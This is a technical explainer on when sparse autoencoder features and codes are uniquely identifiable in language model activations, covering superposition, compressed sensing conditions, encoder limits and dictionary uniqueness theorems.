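# When sparse autoencoder features are identifiable, and what the unexplained residual means

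## Sparse autoencoders and what it means to identify a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned list that may contain millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something specific, such as French text or program code, so that a person can identify what the model represents and then change it. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks through their internal parts.

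Whether the hope is justified depends partly on whether a different list of directions would have fitted the same data equally well. If so, the list reflects the fitting procedure as well as the model. The sum also never quite equals the internal state, and researchers disagree about what the remainder is.

### Features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of n numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, n is 768. The individual numbers are usually hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things.

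SAEs start from the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, break it into two claims: an activation decomposes into features that make sense independently of one another, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. If feature i has direction $d_i$ and strength $z_i$ on the current token, the activation is

$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + \dots$$

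SAEs need a further assumption, sparsity: on any one token, nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. Most text does not mention tennis.

What counts as a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions and tentatively favour properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Here a feature means a variable that the network itself represents, by hypothesis along some direction. The units of an SAE are called latents because it is uncertain whether they match features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes versions of the hypothesis about adding a vector, reading out a property with a linear map, activations as sums of feature directions, and subspaces. SAEs rely on the claim about sums. A linear map that detects French in an activation is evidence for the claim about reading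 out, but it doesn't establish whether "French" is one of the terms in the sum.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more than 768 features. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, representing more features than there are dimensions. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so this is possible if the network can tolerate some interference between features. Interference does less harm when features are sparse, because two overlapping features are rarely active together. They trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. *How Many Features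 Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows theoretically that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if later layers must read each feature with a linear map.

Superposition is the reason for using a list of more than n directions. The longer list also makes uniqueness harder to establish, because more than n directions in n dimensions always overlap and can partly substitute for one another.

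### The autoencoder

An SAE of width m has m latents, each with a direction. Those directions are the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, with n rows and m columns. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a list of m latent values, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

W is the encoder matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most values to zero. The support of the code is the set of latents that stay nonzero. Training adjusts all of these parameters to reduce a loss of the form

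$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, S punishes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the exchange rate. For a sense of scale, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

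The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. The original recipe uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and takes S to be the L1 norm, the sum of the latent values. This is easy to train but penalises the size of a value as well as its presence. If a single latent with a unit direction should have the value a, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The code is therefore too small by λ/2 even when the direction is exactly right. Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every direction also halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the usual rule is that dictionary columns have length one.

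TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, drops the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest values, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is the number of nonzero latents. Because that number changes in jumps as a threshold moves, it gives ordinary gradient descent no usable gradient, so the paper estimates one from the values that fall in a narrow window around each threshold. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

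Three quantities describe the result. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, which for TopK is simply k. The residual is what the SAE fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the size of the residual with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

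A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the mean activation has an FVU of 1.

### One activation, several explanations

Even with two dimensions and three directions, many codes can reconstruct the same activation exactly. For example, with the unit vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $x = (3, 4)$ equals both $3d_1 + 4d_2$ and $5d_3$. More generally, the code $(3 - 0.6t,\; 4 - 0.8t,\; t)$ reconstructs $x$ exactly for every $t$ from 0 to 5. Reconstruction error is zero for all of these codes, so it can't be used to select one. Allowing only one active latent leaves only $5d_3$. Because no two of the three directions are parallel, at most one one-latent code can fit any nonzero activation exactly.

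Now take $x = (4, 4)$. No single direction passes through it, so the code needs at least two latents.

| Code (values for d₁, d₂, d₃) | Active latents | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) + (0, 4, 0) = (4, 4, 0) | 2 | 8 |
| (1, 0, 5) | 2 | 6 |
| (2.5, 2, 2.5) | 3 | 7 |

A limit of two active latents removes the last row and leaves a tie. (In SAEs that allow negative values, −4/3 of $d_2$ plus 20/3 of $d_3$ makes a three-way tie.) A small L1 penalty breaks the tie in favour of $d_1$ and $d_3$, because their values have the smaller sum. But nothing in the activation supports that choice. If the network switched on features along $d_1$ and $d_2$ at strength 4 each, the L1 answer is wrong, and it will be wrong in the same way every time.

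A limit that is too tight is worse, because the SAE can fit an activation closely without identifying any of the features that produced it. With one latent allowed, the best available fit to x = (4, 4) is $5.6\,d_3$, which uses neither of the two features that produced x. This fit still accounts for 98% of the squared length of x, leaving a residual of (0.64, −0.48).

Different combinations of active features can produce the same activation, and no method can tell from that activation which combination occurred. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three unit directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. With one feature active, a simple ReLU readout recovers it exactly. With all three active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. A method that prefers sparse codes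 will infer that no feature is active, which is correct only if the network never uses all three at once.

### Three questions about uniqueness

In the example, the directions were given and only the code was unknown. Whether the sparse code is unique for a fixed dictionary depends on how the directions overlap and how many are active. Compressed sensing theory gives the exact conditions.

An SAE has to learn its directions, which raises a second question of whether the activations alone determine a unique dictionary. Without sparsity, they never do. Yao and colleagues point out that one can multiply the dictionary D by any invertible matrix B, multiply the code z by $B^{-1}$, and get the same reconstruction, since $(DB)(B^{-1}z) = Dz$. A penalty on individual latent values removes this freedom except for reordering latents and flipping their signs, but more than one dictionary may still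 minimise the loss. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that recovering the true dictionary takes strong structural assumptions even with noiseless data.

Some of those assumptions concern the data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone with a very small vocabulary who looks out of the window each day at a tree beside a sidewalk. One word for the pair is enough unless this person also sees a tree by itself, which would make separate words worthwhile. Similarly, if two features are always active together, no amount of data can distinguish them.

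A unique dictionary does not guarantee unique codes, either. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder with the required sparsity has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some fraction of inputs. Two research groups could therefore agree on every direction in the dictionary but disagree about which ones are active on a given sentence.

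The third question is whether the directions correspond to anything the network uses. Even if the dictionary and code are both unique, they solve a problem the researcher posed, which is to reconstruct activations sparsely, and the network may not use the directions they identify. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space, but it would reveal no structure. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, warns that a latent can have a single clear meaning and help reconstruction without being a causally meaningful unit. For this reason, Shi and colleagues treat recovering a direction and showing its causal role as separate claims. The causal claim requires an intervention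 that changes the feature and tests whether behaviour changes through the supposed pathway.

### Consistent is weaker than correct

"Identifiable" has two meanings in this literature, and it matters which one a result establishes. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate a method that gives the same representation on every run from one that gives the right representation on every run. For SAEs, run-to-run identifiability means that two independent trainings on the same data produce dictionaries D and D′ and codes z and z′ with

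$$D \approx D'\,\Pi^{\top}, \qquad z(x) \approx \Pi\, z'(x),$$

where Π only reorders latents and flips signs. True-feature identifiability means that the learned dictionary and codes match the features that generated the activations, up to order and scale.

If a sparse autoencoder recovers the true dictionary on every training run, its runs must also agree with each other. When each run ends within a distance ε of the true dictionary, any two runs end within 2ε of each other, once their latents are in matching order and on a common scale. So if two runs differ by more than 2ε, at least one of them is more than ε from the true dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls run-to-run agreement a "pre-requisite" for this reason, and finds that the widely used TopK design falls short of it.

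Training runs can agree on a dictionary that misdescribes the network. Principal component analysis, which describes data by perpendicular directions of greatest variance, returns essentially the same directions each time, even when the true feature directions are not perpendicular and the result is therefore wrong. The L1 tie-break on (4, 4) is an error of this kind. For a more realistic case, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that in a dictionary that is optimal under an L1 penalty, no latent turns on only while another is active. But a network might well represent "base64 text" (binary data written out as letters and digits) together with a narrower feature for digits within such text, which is active only when the broader one is. The objective rules out a pair of latents with that pattern, and the broad latent tends to split into narrower ones, so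 every well-trained run can agree on the same wrong dictionary.

Researchers can retrain an SAE on a real language model and compare the learned features across runs, but they cannot compare them with the true features, which are unknown. Disagreement between runs is strong evidence that the SAE has not found the true features, while agreement is much weaker evidence that it has, unless a separate argument shows that the shared features are not an artefact of the training objective.

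### The dispute over the residual

The residual can be large. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, that explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, which leaves an FVU of up to 0.35. Engels, Smith and Tegmark call the residual "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Wider SAEs leave less of it, but Gao and colleagues found that their curves of error against width fit much better with a constant term, which represents the error that would remain however wide the SAE became.

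On the most hopeful reading, the residual consists of rare features that the dictionary has not yet learned. Peng and colleagues give this some theoretical support. Under their assumptions, SAEs recover the most prevalent features first and rarer ones as width increases. If this reading is right, more latents and more data would eventually bring the residual below any apparent floor.

Others suspect that part of the activation is not sparse. Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise as one explanation for their constant term. A dense component that is active on every token would have a similar effect, since a few latents per token cannot capture it. If so, an error floor at fixed sparsity reflects a property of the network, and the sparse form of the linear representation hypothesis describes only part of the network's activations.

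The residual may also come from the SAE's own errors. The L1 penalty leaves λ/2 of a feature in the residual even when the SAE has learned the right direction. A one-pass encoder may miss the best code its dictionary allows. In the two-dimensional example, the residual (0.64, −0.48) appears because the SAE could use only one latent where the network had used two, not because of noise or a rare feature. A different penalty, encoder or k would shrink this kind of residual without adding latents. All of these explanations can be partly true of the same residual, so the practical question is how much of it each one accounts for.

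## Finding the active features when the dictionary is known

Suppose a researcher had the right dictionary, with one column for each feature direction, and only had to work out which features are active on a given token. Engineers have long studied this problem in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long, sparse list of numbers from a short list of measurements. Here the measurements are the n entries of the activation, and the sparse list is the code. The theory gives exact conditions under which only one sparse code fits the activation. It also shows that a typical SAE encoder can miss that code even when no other sparse code fits.

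### When only one sparse code fits

In the two-dimensional example above, codes with one active latent were unique and codes with two were not. David Donoho and Michael Elad gave the general rule in 2003. It depends on the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them, with nonzero weights, equals zero). Every activation has at most one code with k or fewer active latents exactly when

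$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k.$$

The proof is short. If two different codes z and z′, each with at most k active latents, give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero values, so some set of at most 2k columns is linearly dependent and the spark is at most 2k. Conversely, if the spark is at most 2k, some weighted sum of at most 2k columns, with nonzero weights, equals zero. Moving terms to the other side of the equation so that each side has at most k gives two different codes with the same activation.

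The three directions in the plane have spark 3, which is more than 2 but less than 4, so uniqueness holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2. In n dimensions any n + 1 vectors are dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. A generic dictionary, such as one with columns drawn at random from a continuous distribution, reaches this maximum with probability one. In the Pythia-160M setting of Nelson and colleagues (n = 768, m = 4,096, k = 40), a generic dictionary has spark 769, so its codes are unique up to k = 384, well above the 40 active latents.

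### What coherence can certify

Nobody has a practical way to compute the spark of a learned dictionary this large, so the classical test uses a cruder quantity, the coherence μ. This is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different columns, and a computer can find it by comparing all the pairs, about 8.4 million here.

Coherence bounds the spark from below. Suppose s columns of length one satisfy $c_1 d_1 + \dots + c_s d_s = 0$, numbered so that $c_1$ is the largest weight in absolute size. Taking the inner product with $d_1$ gives $c_1 = -\sum_{i \ge 2} c_i\, (d_1 \cdot d_i)$. Each of the s − 1 terms on the right has size at most $\mu |c_1|$, so $(s-1)\mu \ge 1$. Any dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ columns, and every k-sparse code is unique if

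$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Unfortunately μ can't be very small when m is much larger than n. The Welch bound states the limit:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

The bound follows from the m × m table of inner products between columns. The table has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to m. The columns lie in n dimensions, so at most n eigenvalues are nonzero, and their squares sum to at least m²/n. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the table, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Rearranging m²/n ≤ m + m(m − 1)μ² gives the bound.

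For n = 768 and m = 4,096, μ is at least about 0.0325, so the coherence condition becomes k < 15.9. Even for a perfectly spread dictionary, the condition guarantees recovery only up to k = 15, far short of 40. For random directions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.19, which guarantees recovery only up to k = 3.

None of this shows that codes with 40 active latents are ambiguous, because the derivation assumed that every overlap in the set is as large as the worst one and that they all add up in the same direction. A single pair of nearly parallel columns can push μ close to 1 for the whole dictionary, while the spark may still be 769. Passing the test is therefore sufficient for the codes to be unique, but not necessary. Many SAE dictionaries would do badly on it because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, training with nonnegative codes often produces pairs of latents with nearly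 opposite directions, whose absolute cosine is close to 1.

Good spread doesn't guarantee uniqueness either. The three unit vectors at 120 degrees from the previous section have coherence 0.5, which is the Welch bound for three directions in a plane, so no arrangement of three lines has lower coherence. They still sum to zero, so codes stop being unique once all three latents can be active. If codes may be negative, uniqueness already fails with two active latents, because $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$. If codes must be nonnegative, every code with at most two active latents is unique, since two codes for the same activation must differ by the same amount in all three entries. The spark rule allows for either sign, so it is sufficient but stricter than necessary for ReLU and TopK SAEs.

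### Near-ties and noise

Spark guarantees a unique code only when the reconstruction is exact, and SAEs never reconstruct real activations exactly. If two very different codes both nearly reconstruct an activation, a little noise can determine which fits better. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) note that recovering the code is in general unstable under noise, but prove that it becomes stable when the dictionary is favourable and the code is sparse enough.

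The restricted isometry property (RIP), which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced in 2005, is the usual way to say how favourable a dictionary is. A dictionary has the RIP of order s with constant $\delta_s < 1$ if

$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\|z\|^2$$

for every code z with at most s active latents. To see what this adds, apply it to the difference between two k-sparse codes that both reconstruct x to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, and the difference has at most 2k nonzero values, so

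$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}}.$$

The two codes can differ only in proportion to the error ε, so they are equal when ε = 0, as the spark rule implies.

For a typical set of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the lower factor $1-\delta$ is about 0.46, so two codes on such a set can differ by up to about 3ε. On Pythia-160M, the TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained left about 17% of the squared length of the activations unexplained, which makes the error ε about 0.4 for an activation of length one. The bound then allows the two codes to differ by 1.2, more than the length of the activation itself, so it rules out almost nothing. Theorems about noisy recovery assume the noise is smaller than this.

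Checking the RIP is also much harder than checking coherence. For k = 40, it involves sets of 80 columns, and a dictionary of 4,096 columns has about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets. An efficient method that works for every dictionary is unlikely to exist. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, prove that computing the spark and computing the best RIP constants are both NP-hard, so an efficient method for either would also solve a large class of problems widely believed to have no efficient solution. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) shows that a fast RIP test would also give a fast spark test, because one can shrink a matrix until the upper half of the RIP inequality holds automatically, then choose δ so close to 1 that the lower half holds exactly when the spark is large enough.

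Searching a particular dictionary might turn up a small set of linearly dependent columns, which would prove that sparse codes can be ambiguous, but failing to find one proves little. Random matrices satisfy the restricted isometry property (RIP) with high probability when n is large enough, but a learned dictionary isn't random. Nelson and colleagues instead test an approximate RIP only on combinations of latents that occur in the data.

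### Searching for the code

Trying every support is out of the question, since there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096. Two shortcuts are standard.

Basis pursuit finds the code that reconstructs x exactly with the smallest sum of absolute latent values, instead of the fewest active latents. This problem is convex, so computers can solve it efficiently. With noise, the usual version minimizes reconstruction error plus a multiple of this sum, as the loss of an L1-trained SAE does.

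Matching pursuit builds the code greedily. It picks the column that best matches the activation, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats on what is left. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) also recomputes the values of all the chosen latents together after each pick, so that they fit the activation as well as possible.

On the earlier example x = (4, 4), matching pursuit first picks $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with coefficient 5.6, then $d_1 = (1, 0)$ with coefficient 0.64. OMP picks the same features but refits the coefficients to 5 for $d_3$ and 1 for $d_1$, which reconstructs x exactly. Basis pursuit finds the same code, but it is wrong if the network used $d_1$ and $d_2$.

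Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a single sufficient condition under which OMP and basis pursuit both recover the correct sparse code. The coherence condition above implies it, so the bound that guarantees uniqueness also guarantees that both methods find the code. For basis pursuit, $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$ is enough, even with noise. Random directions in the Pythia-160M setting don't meet that condition, because a typical set of 80 columns already has δ of about 0.75. But this condition too is only sufficient, and recovery often succeeds even when δ is well above the limit.

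### What one linear map can read

An SAE reads all its latents with one linear map instead of running basis pursuit. How much worse this is depends on how many dimensions each method needs.

Sparse optimisation can find the active features when the number of dimensions, n, is proportional to k log(m/k). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a single linear map needs far more dimensions if it must read every feature to within a fixed error ε on every k-sparse code. The paper constructs directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, so the total interference from k active features with any reading stays below ε. Random directions overlap this little once n is proportional to k² log m. The paper's lower bound on n nearly matches this, at (k²/log k) · log(m/k).

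The lower bound is harder to prove. The responses of each readout to each feature form an m × m matrix whose diagonal must be close to 1. The matrix has rank at most n, and a low-rank matrix can't be close to the identity everywhere. If n is too small, every sizeable group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem from graph theory then implies that some readout has 2k interfering features. At least k of them shift its output in the same direction, and when k such features are active together, the error exceeds ε. The bound holds even if the readout direction for a feature differs from the feature's own direction, as encoder and decoder weights do in an SAE. It also holds with a bias and an increasing activation function, at least for features that are either on or off, so it covers ReLU encoders. It doesn't strictly cover TopK encoders, because their threshold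 changes with the input.

The requirement to work on *every* code is severe, though. Shi and colleagues give the example of two sparse features stored in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, because it fails only when both are active. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that a linear readout also does much better if occasional failure is acceptable. For random directions and a support fixed in advance, he proves that the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − p, in the absence of noise, if

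$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{p}.$$

| Readout | Must succeed on | Sufficient growth of n | Growth term at k = 40, m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every support | k² log m | 13,300 |
| One linear map, random directions | one fixed support, with high probability | k log m | 330 |
| Basis pursuit | every support | k log(m/k) | 185 |

The last column leaves out constants, which are large. With ε = 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, Vompa's bound requires about 3,800 dimensions, five times the 768 available.

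Suppose 40 features with random directions are active at strength 1 in 768 dimensions, and the encoder computes each latent by projecting the input onto that latent's direction. By a rough estimate, interference then has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The strongest of the 4,056 inactive latents has a value of about 0.8 and the weakest active one about 0.5, so no threshold separates the two groups. Keeping the 40 largest latents would recover about 36 of the active ones. Better encoder weights can't help much because, by the dimension count behind the Welch bound, typical interference stays above about 0.2. Recovery is harder when features have unequal strengths, since the weak ones fall below the interference from the strong ones.

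### The single pass of an SAE encoder

Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun explained in 2010 what a single pass lacks. A standard way of solving the L1 problem repeats the update

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{shrink}\big(z + \eta\, D^{\top}(x - Dz)\big),$$

where η is a step size and shrink moves every value towards zero and sets small ones to exactly zero. Starting from z = 0, the first step is a linear map followed by a threshold, just like an SAE encoder. From the second step on, the term $D^{\top}Dz$ subtracts from each latent's reading whatever the currently active latents already account for. This lets one latent switch off another that merely overlaps with it. Gregor and LeCun kept this correction but learned the matrices from data, so that a few steps did the work of many. As Nelson and colleagues recount, a specialised recurrent network of this kind was necessary even when it could train on correct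 codes from an exact solver.

The same three directions show that this can matter even at k = 1, where every code is unique. Suppose a ReLU latent for $d_3$ has encoder weights $w$ and should stay at zero whenever $d_1$ or $d_2$ is active alone, at any strength. Then its bias can't be positive, and neither can $w \cdot d_1$ or $w \cdot d_2$. But $d_3 = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$, so $w \cdot d_3$ can't be positive either, and the latent never responds to $d_3$, however it is trained. TopK avoids this problem at k = 1, because comparing readings across latents is enough to pick the best single direction.

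The amortisation gap is the loss from using a fast encoder instead of solving for the best code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), it disappears only when the encoder is expressive and well trained enough to return an optimal sparse code for every activation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can't do this. They assume that there are more features than dimensions, that every combination of up to k features can occur (k ≥ 2), and that the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property (RIP), which would let compressed sensing recover the codes.

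Their argument compares the reading for feature i when i is active alone with the reading when feature j is also active. Both must equal the true strength of i, so j must contribute nothing to the reading for i. This holds for every pair, so the matrix of readout responses to features must be diagonal, with rank m. But the readings pass through an activation with only n dimensions, so the rank is at most n, which is a contradiction because m is larger than n. The same argument works for TopK, which leaves the values it keeps unchanged.

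The theorem requires exact values for every possible code, and O'Neill and colleagues stress that it is a worst-case claim. It is therefore consistent with earlier results they cite, which show that one-pass encoders recover most codes with high probability when the codes come from a suitable random distribution and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The proof doesn't estimate the size of the gap. It also doesn't show that the encoder picks the wrong latents, since an encoder that picks the right latents but gets their values slightly wrong would also fail to recover the code exactly.

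The rank argument does, however, undercut one reason for trusting TopK SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that TopK training encourages a round-trip property, in which decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. The spark condition follows directly from that property. But the rank argument rules out an exact round trip for every k-sparse code when m is larger than n. A TopK SAE can have the property only approximately, or only for the codes that occur in its data.

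To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from known dictionaries, mostly with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between inferred and true codes. Among encoders trained directly on the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. Solving for each code individually did best when the true dictionary was supplied. Without the codes or the dictionary, sparse coding, which solves for the code at every training step, beat the SAE by more than 10% on the codes and about 10% on the dictionary. So poor inference during training can also make the learned feature directions less accurate.

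The evidence from a real language model is weaker. On activations from GPT-2 Small, an encoder with one hidden layer reduced the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055 while using 31 active latents instead of 36. In an automated test, GPT-4o explained latents and then predicted when they would be active. The encoder's latents had a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the SAE's. An iterative solver scored no better than the SAE, though O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised it. They compared only against a ReLU SAE, not a TopK or JumpReLU one.

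Some researchers deliberately keep the encoder simple because they worry that a more powerful one would find features that are present in the activation but that the network doesn't use. Like a simple encoder, the network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it may also miss features that only an iterative solver can find. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction excessive, given how many layers of computation produced the activation. Vompa adds that transformers can provably perform iterative sparse inference over several layers. Whether trained models do this is unknown, and the case for stronger encoders partly depends on it.

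### Choosing latents in sequence

A different remedy is to build matching pursuit into the SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces MP-SAE, whose encoder runs a fixed number of matching pursuit steps, each on the remainder from the previous step. The encoder needs no weights of its own because it compares the remainder directly with the dictionary's columns. Each step is linear, but its input depends on which features earlier steps selected, so the encoder can detect features that no single linear map can.

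After each subtraction the remainder is perpendicular to the column just chosen, so its length never increases. It may not stay perpendicular to earlier choices, because MP-SAE omits OMP's readjustment, but it stayed nearly perpendicular in the paper's experiments. For example, x = (3, 4) equals 5$d_3$. Its inner products with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5, so a plain ReLU would leave all three active. Matching pursuit chooses $d_3$ with coefficient 5, which leaves a remainder of zero.

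The encoder affects which dictionaries are usable. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out that theory guarantees one-pass recovery only at low coherence, and argue that ordinary SAEs therefore favour nearly perpendicular columns. On images of handwritten digits, MP-SAE learned a more coherent dictionary than the one-pass SAEs, but the columns it selected for any one image overlapped less. If a network's features overlap strongly, an ordinary SAE may learn the wrong directions because its encoder couldn't use the right ones.

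*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests this on synthetic data with 20 known directions, made up of 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs) pulled the children's directions towards their parents'. A Matryoshka SAE, which is designed to capture hierarchy, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure but also failed when siblings overlapped heavily. The test suits MP-SAE because parents and children were perpendicular by construction. The paper warns that this assumption may not hold elsewhere, and that a greedy method can't revise an early mistake.

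The benefit of better inference depends on the model and the inference method. Vompa compared TopK with MP-SAE and with his own SAE, which repeatedly corrects all the values at once, using 32 active latents for each. On the image model CLIP, both iterative methods raised the explained variance from 0.70 to about 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all three methods explained about 99.9% of the variance, but when he replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.10 with TopK, 0.04 with MP-SAE and 0.13 with 16 rounds of joint correction. He attributes the difference to a few very large values in the language model's codes, which MP-SAE's greedy subtraction removes before they can distort the smaller ones. At these settings, MP-SAE takes about 16 times as much computation as a TopK pass.

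Nelson and colleagues separated the encoder's effect from the dictionary's more directly. They trained pairs of SAEs that allow negative values, then compared which latents were active in the two runs, first with the SAEs' own encoders and then with OMP on the same learned dictionaries. On synthetic data with random directions, the overlap between supports (shared active latents as a fraction of all latents active in either run) was 0.49 with the encoders and 0.91 with OMP, so the dictionaries were good but the encoders used them poorly. On Pythia-160M the result reversed, with an overlap of 0.63 for the encoders and 0.40 for OMP. With a good dictionary, OMP should do at least as well as an encoder's single pass, so the problem on real activations is more likely the dictionary, whose columns leave too many near-ties for any solver to resolve consistently.

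## When the dictionary itself is unique

Even perfect inference is of little use if the dictionary is wrong. Several theorems give conditions under which only one dictionary can reproduce the activations with sparse codes, up to the order and scale of its columns. The theorems share a geometric idea and differ mainly in their assumptions about the data.

### Recovering directions from subspaces

Suppose a dictionary has three linearly independent directions, with two active at a time. Activations that use features 1 and 2 all lie in one plane, and activations that use features 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes intersect in a line, which gives the direction of feature 1. Another dictionary that reproduces every activation with two active latents must have the same planes, and therefore the same lines, unless it can cover the activations in one true plane with pieces of several of its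 own planes.

When there are few activations, more than one dictionary can sometimes fit them exactly. In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2019) place nine activations on three planes, three on each, and show that two different dictionaries fit all nine exactly. Random activations would almost never line up this way, but the example refuted a published uniqueness theorem because the nine points satisfy its conditions.

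When each activation has only one active latent, one activation per feature is enough to make the dictionary unique. Each activation is a multiple of one column of the true dictionary and also of one column of the rival dictionary. Two true columns can't share a rival column, because they would then be parallel, which a spark above 2 rules out. So each true column matches a different rival column, up to scale.

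In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved that, under certain assumptions, the activations determine the dictionary and all the codes, up to order and scale. The theorem holds for any k, the number of nonzero values in each code. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) lists the assumptions. The true dictionary has spark above 2k. Every code has exactly k nonzero values, and every possible support of size k occurs in at least k + 1 samples. Any k + 1 codes with the same support span k dimensions, and any k + 1 codes with different supports span k + 1. The theorem rules out only rival dictionaries that, together with their codes, meet the same conditions. Cohen and Gillis object that the condition on codes with different supports practically assumes uniqueness from the start.

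Hillar and Sommer dropped the conditions on the rival, which can be any dictionary of m columns that fits the data with at most k active latents. They still require the true dictionary to have spark above 2k. If someone fixes such a dictionary and then draws k + 1 random codes for each support, the result is unique with probability one. They also construct a single list of codes that works for every such dictionary, but it is much longer. With $\binom{m}{k}$ for the number of possible supports, the sample sizes are

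$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k} \quad\text{for random codes, and}\quad k\binom{m}{k}^2 \quad\text{for the universal list.}$$

In the Pythia-160M setting (m = 4,096, k = 40), the smaller of these is about 10⁹⁸. Nelson and colleagues trained their SAEs in this setting on 512 million activations.

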